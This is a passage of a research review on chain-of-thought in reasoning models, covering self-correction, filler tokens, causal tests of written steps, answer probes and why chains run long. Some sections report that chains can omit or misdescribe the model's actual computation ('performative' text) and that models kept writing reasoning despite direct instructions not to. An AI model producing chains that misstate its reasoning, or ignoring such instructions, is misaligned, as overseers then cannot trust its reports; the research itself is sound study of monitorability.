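The 43 successes are hard to interpret because the researchers chose only cases with wrong answers. A model asked to explain a failure learns that it has failed, which it would not know in normal use. The same prompt might make it abandon right answers, but the experiment didn't test any. There was also no control in which the model continued again from the cut without the prompt, and a second attempt would have solved some of the problems by chance. The experiment does show that the models could solve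 many of the problems they first got wrong.

### Recovering before the answer

The main evidence for self-correction comes from *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), which looks at whole chains. The researchers compared 15 open-weight reasoning and ordinary models, each with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on three text benchmarks and three with images. GPT-4o labelled each of 15,282 responses for nine behaviours and seven kinds of failure, using the question, the right answer and the model's full output.

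Reasoning models explicitly revised an earlier claim in 21–55% of responses, compared with 3–15% for the ordinary models. In a sample of 300 chains, the first revision came before the model committed to its answer 99% of the time, and on average about a third of the way through the chain. The models that Kang and colleagues studied typically reached their first candidate answer after 59% to 85% of their tokens. So a study that counts only revisions made after the first candidate answer misses many of them, and if an earlier revision fixed a mistake, the study records the answer as right on the first try.

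Nyandwi and colleagues define the recovery rate as the share of right answers among responses with at least one failure. For text, the failures are factual errors, invalid logic, misreading the question, missing knowledge, skipping necessary steps, inventing reasons for an answer already chosen, and lucky guesses. The table gives the recovery rates, along with the share of all responses that GPT-4o labelled as lucky guesses:

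| Benchmark | Recovery, reasoning models | Recovery, ordinary models | Lucky guesses, reasoning models | Lucky guesses, ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | 23.0% | 8.4% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| MATH-500 | 40.8% | 17.8% | 7.9% | 3.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (specialist knowledge) | 16.8% | 6.3% | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% | 11.9% | 27.0% |
| MMMU (knowledge with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% | 11.5% | 18.3% |
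| LogiQA2 (logic questions) | 11.1% | 24.5% | 4.4% | 11.8% |

On the first three benchmarks, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often. On LogiQA2 they recovered less than half as often and were also less accurate overall (54.1% against 58.4%). Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that this benchmark rewards quickly recognising the form of an argument, so skipping steps often works.

The lucky guesses suggest a different reading. GPT-4o's instructions define a lucky guess as a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, so each one counts as a failure followed by a recovery. On all six benchmarks, the group with the higher recovery rate also had more lucky guesses.

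We can estimate how much this matters from the published rates. Responses with no detected failure were right 96–99% of the time. Reasoning models scored 81.4% on MATH-500 with a recovery rate of 40.8%, so about 29% of their responses must have contained a failure, and about 12% must have contained one and still ended right. Lucky guesses were 7.9% of responses, or about two thirds of the recoveries. That leaves other recoveries in about 4% of responses, compared with about 2% for ordinary models. This difference accounts for roughly 2 points of the reasoning models' 7-point lead. On LogiQA2, the same calculation leaves just over 1% for each group, so the ordinary models' advantage in recovery almost disappears.

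These estimates may also miss the most successful self-corrections. If a model makes a mistake and fixes it two lines later, GPT-4o may well judge the whole chain sound. And since GPT-4o had the right answer, it may have checked responses that ended wrong more closely for failures.

Recovery doesn't always raise scores either. On MMLU-Pro, reasoning models recovered much more often than the comparison models but also made more logical errors (in 51.1% of responses, against 41.4%), and the two groups had almost the same accuracy.

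Comparing chains for the same question gives better evidence that revising helps. Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight chains for each of 250 MATH-500 problems from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model. On questions where some chains contained a revision and others didn't, the chains with a revision were 27 percentage points more accurate on average. For the ordinary version of the model, the difference was 8 points. Question difficulty can't explain these differences, because the chains being compared answer the same question. But GPT-4o may have been more likely to label a change as a correction because the final answer was right, and the model may also catch mistakes more easily in chains that are going well for other reasons.

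The association seems to weaken in larger models. On MathVista, responses with a revision were 30 points more accurate than those without one for models with 2 billion parameters, but only 6 points more accurate for models with 32 billion. Larger models may make fewer mistakes that a visible revision can fix. Outside researchers can't check this in the leading closed models, because a revision in the hidden chain may not appear in the published response.

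Expressing more doubt is not a substitute for revising an answer. Telling the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model to voice doubt at every step lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.8% to 80.2%.

### Reflection as training data

Even reflections that never change an answer may be useful for training. Kang and colleagues took chains by R1 and Qwen3-8B that reached the right answer and stated it more than six times. They cut copies of each chain at each of the first six candidate answers and had the original model write a final answer from there. They grouped the copies by number of candidates and fine-tuned two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the set with six candidates per chain covered about half as many problems as the set with one.

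With Qwen3-8B's chains, the models trained on six candidates scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on one. Better first answers contributed 3.75 points of this gain, and what the models wrote afterwards contributed 0.3. With R1's chains, the gain was 3.8 points, of which better first answers contributed 2.65.

This is surprising because the extra training text comes after the answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that later passages often solve the problem another way, so the student model is trained on several methods for each problem. If so, reflection works as extra worked solutions, but the researchers didn't test this directly. A good control would replace the later passages with separate solutions to the same problems, or with plain restatements of the answer.

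The same team also tried to teach models to correct themselves. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had two chains by Qwen3-8B, one that corrected a wrong answer and one whose candidate answers were all correct. They trained models on mixtures in which the share of correcting chains ranged from 0% to 100%. The share made no consistent difference to accuracy or to the chance that a correct candidate followed a wrong one, which stayed at around 4–6%. In the Countdown experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, by contrast, examples of checking and backtracking made later reinforcement learning much more effective. This may be because reinforcement learning gives a model practice on its own mistakes, which copying another model's corrections does not.

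Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to make models much better at correcting their first answers. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after such training. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter one, while the contribution of later reflections to accuracy rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

### How much of the advantage this explains

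Late revision can explain only a small part of reasoning models' gains. On the 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 solved 61.8% and GPT-4o 24.7%, a gap of 37 percentage points. The eight models here gained at most 3.5 points on average after their first candidate answer. Late revision therefore probably accounts for less than a tenth of a gap that size, though the comparison is rough because the problems and models differ.

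Newer models may be better at self-correction. Chen and colleagues found that self-monitoring was associated with right answers in MiniMax-M2, a more recent reasoning model, but not in R1. They don't report how many wrong answers MiniMax-M2 corrected.

The share due to early repair could be much larger, but nobody has a good estimate of it. Most revisions seem to happen before the first answer, and Qwen3-8B could fix two thirds of its early errors when a remark during the first solution pointed them out. But a high first-answer score could also come from making fewer mistakes, and researchers can't distinguish a chain without errors from one that recovered from them by counting answers. To measure early repair, they would have to mark the errors that occur before the first answer without knowing how the chain ends, then count how many the model fixes and how often it still reaches the right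 answer when they block the fix.

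## Whether the written words carry the reasoning

Counting the repairs in a chain assumes that the words do some work. When a model writes "that should be 102", the new number may change what it computes next, or the model may have been heading for the right answer anyway. People who argue about this often run together three different claims:

- The model needs the extra tokens, and would do worse if it had to answer at once.
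- The model needs the content of those tokens, and other text of the same length would not help as much.
- The text describes what the network computes, so a reader can learn from it how the model got its answer.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. If a model can use a row of dots for extra computation, it needs the tokens but not their content. If a model wrote "apple" whenever it meant 7, its later steps would depend on that word, but an English reader would learn nothing from it. A chain can also describe a computation accurately without being needed, as when the model works out 17 × 6 within one pass and then writes down the working.

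*State over Tokens* (2025) similarly distinguishes reasoning tokens from reasoning text, which is the same tokens as a reader understands them. It treats the tokens as a way to carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next, and argues that their English meaning is a poor guide to that role.

### Thinking with dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested whether a model can benefit from tokens with no content. Their main task, 3SUM, gives the model a list of digit strings and asks whether any three add up to zero in every position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. Take A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13. One way to solve it is to add every pair and look for the string that would complete it:

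| Pair | Sum | String needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 70 | 30 | No |
| A + C | 27 | 83 | No |
| A + D | 18 | 92 | No |
| B + C | 97 | 13 | Yes, D |
| B + D | 88 | 22 | Yes, C |
| C + D | 35 | 75 | Yes, B |

The rows don't depend on each other, so a network can work on all of them at the same time. If dots follow the question, the network can use each dot to add one pair in one layer and search for the missing string in the next. At the answer token, it then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot.

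Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch. On lists of 12 strings, it reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without them, it got 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many training steps. On lists of six, it learned the task with or without dots.

The dots add parallel computation but, unlike written results, no serial computation. The computation at a later dot can use what lower layers computed at earlier dots, but the longest path from question to answer is still no longer than the stack of layers. Even with many dots, a transformer can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve.

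The model also needed training on chains that wrote out the pair sums, which made up half of its examples. The other half had dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. They also tried chains in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they do in ordinary reasoning. In eight of nine runs, this training didn't help the model use the dots, and in the ninth it helped only a little. Ordinary text therefore seems a poor way to learn this skill, which is consistent with earlier tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler.

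### Filler in newer models

Newer models benefit from filler text before the answer, even though nobody trained them to use it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had been trained with reinforcement learning to write chains of thought. They put dots, counting numbers or letters of the alphabet between the question and the answer, and showed the model five solved examples in the same format.

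| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, added | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| A short system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler before the question didn't help, as we would expect, because those tokens can't attend to later text. Scrambled numbers or letters helped less than ordered ones. Qwen 3 480B, another large model, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition, so not every model of this size has the ability.

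To see what happens at the filler dots, Brauer and colleagues decoded the activations at each layer as if it were the last. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two facts, the first fact appeared at early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both facts usually still appeared, but the sum was missing.

They then tested whether the answer depends on these activations. They took pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts, and replaced the activations at the filler positions for one question with those from the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th most likely to 11th, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The activations at the dots therefore held information that the model used, though usually not enough to determine its answer.

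The same decoding suggests that filler works differently from a written chain. With filler, the intermediate values in the equations appeared in the same order across layers as without it, but were spread over many positions. In a written chain, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This fits the view that dots give a model more room to compute within a single pass, while writing gives it more passes in sequence, although Brauer and colleagues compared the two on only one task.

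Filler also helps a reasoning model. When Kimi K2.5 was prevented from writing out its reasoning, adding filler raised its score on the equations from 31% to 46%. We can't infer from this how much of its normal chain works as filler. The gains levelled off and then shrank when the filler got very long, so extra positions alone are unlikely to explain why R1 benefits from thousands of tokens.

### Mazes with the wrong traces

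The best-known argument that the content of a reasoning trace doesn't matter comes from Kambhampati's lab. For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), the lab trained small models from scratch on maze problems, each paired with a trace and a solution. According to Quanta Magazine, replacing the correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones didn't reduce performance. Even a model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace before a correct solution.

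The first of these results shows that training on traces can produce good answers even when the traces are unrelated to the problem. It is weaker evidence about a model trained on relevant traces. If the trace never helps to predict the solution, training does not teach the model to use it, so the model has to find the solution some other way.

A blog post by Zhong, written in early 2026, describes an experiment that shows this happening by degrees. His team trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions with two operations, where every number is a remainder after division by 97. An example in this format might be:

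23 × 49 + 5 → 60 + 5 → 65

A model could compute 65 from the written 60 or directly from the original expression. Both methods always give the right answer, so a researcher can't determine from accuracy which one the model used, but can test this by changing the 60 to 70. A model that uses the written step should then answer 75, while one that bypasses it should still answer 65.

Zhong's model relied heavily on the written step when the training data had no errors. When the team put random numbers into the written steps of enough training examples, the model learned to bypass them. It kept using the written step even when errors were slightly more common there than in the question. With more noise, the model first learned to use the step, then relied on it less later in training.

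Zhong's result would lead us to expect the model in the maze experiment with irrelevant traces to learn to ignore the written steps, because they were noise. The invalid traces with correct solutions are harder to dismiss, because the model that wrote them was trained only on correct traces. They show that a correct solution doesn't guarantee a sound derivation, though an error in a trace may concern a part of the maze that the solution never uses.

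A small model trained from scratch can show that something is possible, but it is a poor guide to how often it happens in a large one. R1's base model was trained on an enormous amount of text in which a stated result usually matters for the next sentence. A model trained only on mazes has not learned from such text to use what it has already written. Zhong suggests that clean reasoning traces may teach a pattern-matching model to use its written steps, but he has tested this only on synthetic arithmetic.

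### Replacing the words in a real chain

Another approach is to change the text when the model answers, without changing the training. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* with five open-weight reasoning models, three from the Qwen3 family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has 198 hard science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions with up to ten options.

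Each model first wrote a full chain. The team cut the chain after every tenth of its length, made the model answer immediately with one letter, and recorded the probability of each option. They then repeated this with other text of the same length in place of the chain. The table shows how full-length text changed accuracy compared with no chain at all, as a range over the models and benchmarks:

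| Text before the forced answer | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own chain | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| A chain for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |

Most of the benefit came from text about the question being asked, in the right order. Random tokens barely helped and a chain for another question often hurt, so neither length nor the general style of reasoning explains the gain. Ballon and colleagues think the shuffled chains helped because shuffling leaves some useful words intact.

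This result need not contradict the maze experiment, because the two experiments introduced irrelevant reasoning at different stages. The maze models were trained on irrelevant traces throughout, so they could learn to do without them. The models here had learned from relevant chains and were given an irrelevant one only when they had to answer, so it could mislead them.

Random tokens may disrupt a model enough to cancel any benefit from the extra computation, so the result with random tokens doesn't show that extra positions are useless, either. Brauer and colleagues, who gave their models examples of how to use filler, found that scrambled filler helps less than orderly filler.

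A more serious problem is that a finished chain usually contains the answer. If the chain concludes that the answer is C, the model can copy the C without using the rest. A chain from another question could lower accuracy in the same way, by supplying the wrong letter. Accuracy rose throughout the chain, but most steeply over its last 40%. In Kang and colleagues' study of mathematics problems, models also tended to state their first answer in the later part of the chain. A useful control would remove every statement of the answer and keep the working.

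Wording can affect an answer without adding any reasoning. In 27% of its chains, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, wrote a formatting command that puts a box around the final answer. The command biased the model's forced answer towards option A, and its accuracy fell over the last tenth of the chain.

Ballon and colleagues also gave partial chains that had led one model to a wrong answer to a different, usually stronger one. This is a good test of the words, because the second model receives the text but none of the first model's activations. Here is how often it repeated the same wrong answer on MMLU-Pro:

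| Share of the first model's chain | Second model answers at once | Second model keeps thinking first |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28–42% | 14–24% |
| 80% | 57–75% | 40–60% |

The two models would sometimes agree anyway, because they can independently choose the same wrong option. The questions that the first model still got wrong after 80% of its chain were probably also harder than those it got wrong after 20%. But the sharp rise in agreement suggests that reading the written argument makes the second model more likely to reach the same conclusion. Letting the model continue weakened the effect considerably, so the text influences the answer without determining it.

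### Which sentences matter

If the content matters, the next step is to find out where in the chain it matters. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling to find the sentences that most affect the final answer. One simple way to score a sentence is to compare the share of each final answer a with the sentence kept, P(a), and with it removed, Q(a):

D = ½ Σ<sub>a</sub> |P(a) − Q(a)|

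Suppose that with the sentence included, the model answers 42 in 80% of continuations and 38 in the other 20%, and that without it, the model gives each answer half the time. Then D = ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so including the sentence shifts 30 percentage points of the outcomes from 38 to 42.

Bogdan and colleagues use the term "thought anchors" for the most influential sentences, which are mainly those that plan or deal with uncertainty. Hu and colleagues report that particular attention heads prioritize the steps that most affect the answer. It makes sense that plans score highly, because a sentence such as "Count the cases where it fails instead" can redirect the next thousand tokens, while a model that loses the line "6 × 7 = 42" will probably just write it again. The arithmetic could still be essential despite a low score, because the thought-anchors method measures how hard a sentence is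 to replace.

A plan can also influence the answer, through the text that follows it, without describing how the network chose that plan. So although resampling is good evidence that content matters, it is poor evidence that a reader can trust the reasons a model gives for its choices.

Many steps seem to matter very little. Weiyan Shi and colleagues studied leading open-weight reasoning models on mathematics benchmarks in 2025. According to Quanta Magazine, they found that between 30% and 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, and that removing half of the steps barely reduced performance. The correct check that one model ignored in the experiment by Zhao, Sun and colleagues was one such step.

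Steps that can be removed from a finished chain without changing the answer may still have contributed to it. If a chain derives 42 twice, removing either derivation may change nothing, while removing both might make the answer wrong. A step can also be useful when the model writes it but unnecessary later. For example, "Try small cases first" may lead the model to write out the small cases, and once they are in the chain, that sentence can be removed. To show that the model never needed a step, researchers would have to block both the step and its equivalents during generation.

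The result counts against the idea that every line of a chain is a step in one argument. It also fits the earlier evidence that most late reflections only confirm an answer. But if 30–60% of steps have little effect, the other 40–70% have a larger one, which would be surprising if the text served only to use up tokens.

### Steps that the model never writes

A different problem for the claim that a chain describes the computation is that models can carry out intermediate steps without writing them. Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic, whose researchers can examine the activations of its closed Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does.

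Their tool estimates how a small change to the activations h at one layer affects what the model may write now or later. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, which gives one matrix J<sub>ℓ</sub> for each layer ℓ:

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[ ∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> ], with t′ ≥ t

They then multiply the activations by this matrix and convert the result into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Because of the averaging, a high score means that the activations make a word more likely in general, not just in this sentence.

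Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The word "spider" scores highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

They repeated this on 50 questions with one unwritten step. The exchange produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answer. This suggests that the model first finds the animal and then uses it to find the number, and that the result isn't just due to the "spider" component already containing some "8".

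Some prompts involve more than one hidden step. Opus 4.5 answers "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The value 21 scored highest about 70% of the way through the network, followed by 42, and then by 49 only in the final layers. The values therefore appeared in the order the calculation requires.

A model can also compute one thing while it writes another. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in its activations partway through the word "crookedly". The experiment shows only that this is possible, since the model was explicitly told to do it.

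The method can miss steps that have no single-word name, and exchanges worked less well for small numbers than for countries. The examples also involve only a few hidden steps, while a hard mathematics problem may need hundreds. Still, the results suggest that a written chain leaves out some of the steps the model takes. This fits the earlier finding that chains for adding a list of numbers grow more slowly than the list, probably because the model adds several numbers in one pass.

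The written steps can be true even if the model leaves others out, just as a mathematician who writes "so x = 4" leaves out some thinking. The chain is misleading only if hidden computation determines the answer and the text gives a different reason. These experiments mostly used short prompts without a long chain, so they don't show how often that happens in a reasoning model.

### What people think the traces are

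Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says in Quanta Magazine that reasoning models do get better results, but that their text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside them, and that much of it isn't useful and can be removed. The findings above mostly support her, though the text that remains seems to contribute a lot to reaching the answer.

Kambhampati thinks a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the chain fills the context with text that makes a good answer easier to retrieve, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. He thinks the words barely matter, though related ones may help. In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), his group criticises researchers who treat the length of a trace as a measure of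 effort and disputes the "society of thought" account by Kim and colleagues.

If this is right, invalid traces should often come with correct answers, as they did in the mazes, and shuffled chains should keep some of their benefit, as Ballon and colleagues found. But shuffling destroyed most of the benefit, which is hard to explain if the words barely matter. The filler experiment is also hard to explain. Its equations used nonsense variable names and random numbers, so the models can't have retrieved the answers, yet the intermediate values appeared in order and the answers depended on them. Kambhampati could reply that the model retrieves the form of each step and fills in the numbers. That may be true, but then it is less clear how retrieval differs from carrying out the steps.

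He also argues that it would be much harder for a language model to describe its reasoning step by step than to guess the solution. For some problems, though, writing the steps is easier. In the parity experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues, small models learned the long solution quickly but did no better than chance with the short one. The models needed those chains to reach the answer, whether or not the chains described anything else that happened in the network.

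Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view, that the model reasons the way a person would. When Quanta asked whether OpenAI's proof about the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, had relied on outside software, he said people could look at the released chain of thought. But OpenAI had released a summary of the chain, rewritten by two human experts with the help of another OpenAI model. Such a summary can show that an argument is sound, but not which parts of the original text the model used.

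If Bubeck is right, the content of a chain should matter, plans should matter a great deal, and changing a result should change what follows from it. The resampling results and the comparison with other text support the first two predictions. Redundant steps and arithmetic that isn't written out aren't strong evidence against him, because people also repeat themselves and do sums in their heads. The invalid maze traces are harder to reconcile with his view, but they come from a small model, and he can fairly object that newer systems may behave differently, which outsiders can't check without the raw chains.

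Training gives some reason to expect chains to contain useful steps but unreliable descriptions of how the model reached them. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful chains. Rewarding correct answers favours text that helps the model reach them. The model loses no reward for wrongly explaining where a correct number came from, but it can lose reward if later steps use a wrong number.

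A good test of these views would therefore change only a number or a plan partway through a long chain, and separately change only the explanations. If the model reasons from what it has written, changing a number should alter the results that depend on it, unless the model detects the change. If the words mainly help it recall information, most such changes should make little difference. Zhong's experiment is a version of half of this test, with chains only one step long.

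## Why the model goes on, and what makes it stop

If much of a chain does little for the answer, the model could often have stopped sooner. To measure how much sooner, researchers look for three moments:

| Moment | How researchers find it |
|---|---|
| The forced answer becomes right | Cut the chain at many points, make the model answer, and compare with the answer key |
| A probe can read the final answer | Train a probe to predict the answer that the model will end up giving |
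| The model closes the chain | Find the marker that ends the thinking |

In a hypothetical chain of 3,000 tokens, a probe might first detect the answer at token 600, and the model might first give the right answer if forced to respond at token 900. Reaching an answer would account for the first 900 tokens, but not for why the model continued for another 2,100.

The first two moments can come in either order because they may concern different answers. If the model ends on a wrong answer, a probe may detect that answer early even though the forced answer never becomes right. The state reached at either moment can also be temporary. *The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) tracked the probability of the right answer's first token in chains by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. In 27% of the chains that ended correctly, this probability rose above 90% and then dropped before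 it settled.

### Reading an answer before the text states it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied these gaps in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of questions with four options each: MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall of facts, and the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond. At many points in each chain, they compared three ways to predict the option that the model would finally choose:

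- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- The model gave a forced answer.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it had settled on, if any.

Probes that read a single token did little better than guessing. The team therefore used a probe that combines many tokens, which in outline computes

p = softmax( W Σ<sub>t</sub> a<sub>t</sub>h<sub>t</sub> + b )

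Here h<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations at token t, and the weights a<sub>t</sub> add up to 1. The probe learns which tokens to weight heavily. The team trained it on MMLU chains cut at random lengths, and it also worked on GPQA.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer often matched the final answer from the very beginning, long before the reader could find an answer in the text. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together, most clearly for R1. Boppana and colleagues summarise this by comparing how fast accuracy rises for the probe and for the reader. A difference of zero means that they rise at the same rate:

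| | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is much weaker for GPT-OSS. Also, a probe that starts out accurate has little room to improve, so the measure mostly reflects how early the probe can read the answer.

Model size also matters. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the MMLU probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. A small model may need to reason through a question that R1 can answer from memory.

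Boppana and colleagues call text "performative" if the model keeps writing as though undecided when its activations already point firmly to one answer. In one example, R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned more than 90% probability to option B before R1 had written anything, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

The label can also cover text that affects the answer, though. The reader reports an answer only once the text commits to one, so a chain that compares four options before choosing would show a gap even if each comparison could have changed the result. In another example, about Python syntax, the probe reached 90% for option B. At step 38, R1 took into account that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe moved to another answer, so a program that stopped the chain at 90% would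 have kept the wrong answer.

Such cases seem to be uncommon on easy questions. Boppana and colleagues report that stopping when the probe is confident saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. Stopping R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and again kept 97%. Most of R1's text on MMLU therefore adds little to its accuracy. R1 does seem to need the text it writes on GPQA, because even its forced answers are poor until it has written a good part of the chain.

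### Do reversals follow real changes?

If a model wrote "wait" while its activations held steady on one answer, that would be good evidence that the text was idle. Boppana and colleagues looked for this in R1's MMLU chains, using Gemini to label backtracks, reconsiderations and sudden realisations. In 215 of 522 chains, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. Those chains had 0.020 of these events per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest.

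According to the paper's abstract, turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, which is too strong a description of a difference of about two to one. Even the steadiest chains contained a turning point every 50 steps, and the comparison group included every chain that started below 90%.

The timing is even less clear. The team counted a shift when the probability of the leading option changed by 20 points between two steps, then looked at windows of ten steps. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered twice as often after a shift as in windows without one, but this pattern did not hold on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, turning points tended to come before the shifts. The results changed substantially with other window sizes and thresholds. So reversals are more common in chains where the answer is unsettled, but we can't say that a change in the activations usually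 triggers them, or that they trigger the change.

### What further reasoning is worth

A program that watches a chain can measure confidence without a probe or an answer key. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, did this for 480 chains that Nemotron-Nano-8B, a small reasoning model from Nvidia, wrote for AIME 2024. They cut each chain just before every "Wait" and had the model give a forced answer. Their confidence score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's n tokens:

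c = exp( (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub> )

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 1, then c is about 0.90. Answers with a higher c were right more often and matched the final answer more often, but c isn't the chance that an answer is right.

The team then scored the value of carrying on from each cut:

U = 1[final answer right] − 1[forced answer right]

U is +1 if the rest of the chain corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it makes a right answer wrong, and 0 otherwise. Average U was highest when confidence was low and fell close to zero when confidence was high. Yet after confidence first reached 0.95, the model wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens, and many chains continued for more than 10,000.

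Jayabahu and Adeleke found a similar gap in their 7-billion-parameter model. Its confidence levelled off after a median of about 1,650 tokens, but the same chains ran to about 3,700, or 2.2 times as long. These figures exclude the 13% of chains in which confidence never levelled off within the 16,000-token limit.

They also report that the extra text lowered accuracy overall. If the model had stopped at the best moment, its accuracy on their development problems would have been 82.3% instead of 66.4%. After that moment, its answer went from right to wrong on 21.0% of problems and from wrong to right on 5.1%. But their confidence signal tracks the right answer, which the model doesn't have. When a moment is chosen because the right answer is already likely, the model has more chances to lose a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The average near zero that Hosseini and colleagues found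 is a fairer estimate, because they selected moments using only the model's own probabilities.

### Asking a model not to think

Users can turn off thinking in many models, or ask for only the answer. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested how well this works in six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. They had GPT-5.5 judge whether the visible text contained at least one step of reasoning, and people who checked a sample agreed with it 98.8% of the time. Here is how often such a step appeared:

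| Type of question | Thinking mode off or minimal | Also told to answer without any reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62% |

Lei and colleagues call this persistence "thinking inertia". The middle column is weak evidence for it, because turning off the thinking mode doesn't tell a model to leave out its working, and most people expect a mathematics answer to show working. The 62% is more striking because those models had received a direct instruction.

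Writing out the reasoning also seems to help. In the five models whose thinking mode can be fully disabled, the strict instruction lowered accuracy on open-ended mathematics by about 15 percentage points. When a harsher method started the model's reply with "The answer is" and an open box for the result, average accuracy in four models fell from 84% to 33%. On yes-or-no questions, the strict instruction removed nearly all the reasoning with almost no loss of accuracy.

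The form of a question affects whether the model writes out its reasoning, even when the mathematics stays the same. Lei and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, with thinking turned off, on numerical multiple-choice questions and rewritten versions of them. It wrote out reasoning for 87% of the original questions and 90% of the open-ended versions, but only 37% of the versions that asked it to confirm or reject a proposed answer.

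The models in this experiment therefore kept writing for mostly different reasons than models that continue after settling on an answer. On open-ended problems, they often hadn't reached the answer yet, so more text could still help. The study covers only visible text, so a closed model that complies may still have produced hidden reasoning.

### Three explanations for the overrun

That leaves the text that a model writes after its answer has settled. There are three main explanations, and each suggests a different way to shorten chains:

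| Explanation | What should shorten the chains |
|---|---|
| Training put no price on extra text | Charging for length, or rewarding more short successes |
| The model has a signal that it could stop, but makes little use of it | Strengthening the signal, with no reward for being brief |
| Sampling misses good places to stop | Changing only how a program picks tokens |

### No price on extra text

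A model rewarded only for its final answer loses no reward by checking a correct answer ten more times, as long as it does not change it. This leaves aside side effects of the loss formula.

If the extra checking turns a right answer into a wrong one, GRPO penalises the whole chain, including the part that found the right answer. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this change of answer "answer drift" in *Know When to Stop*.

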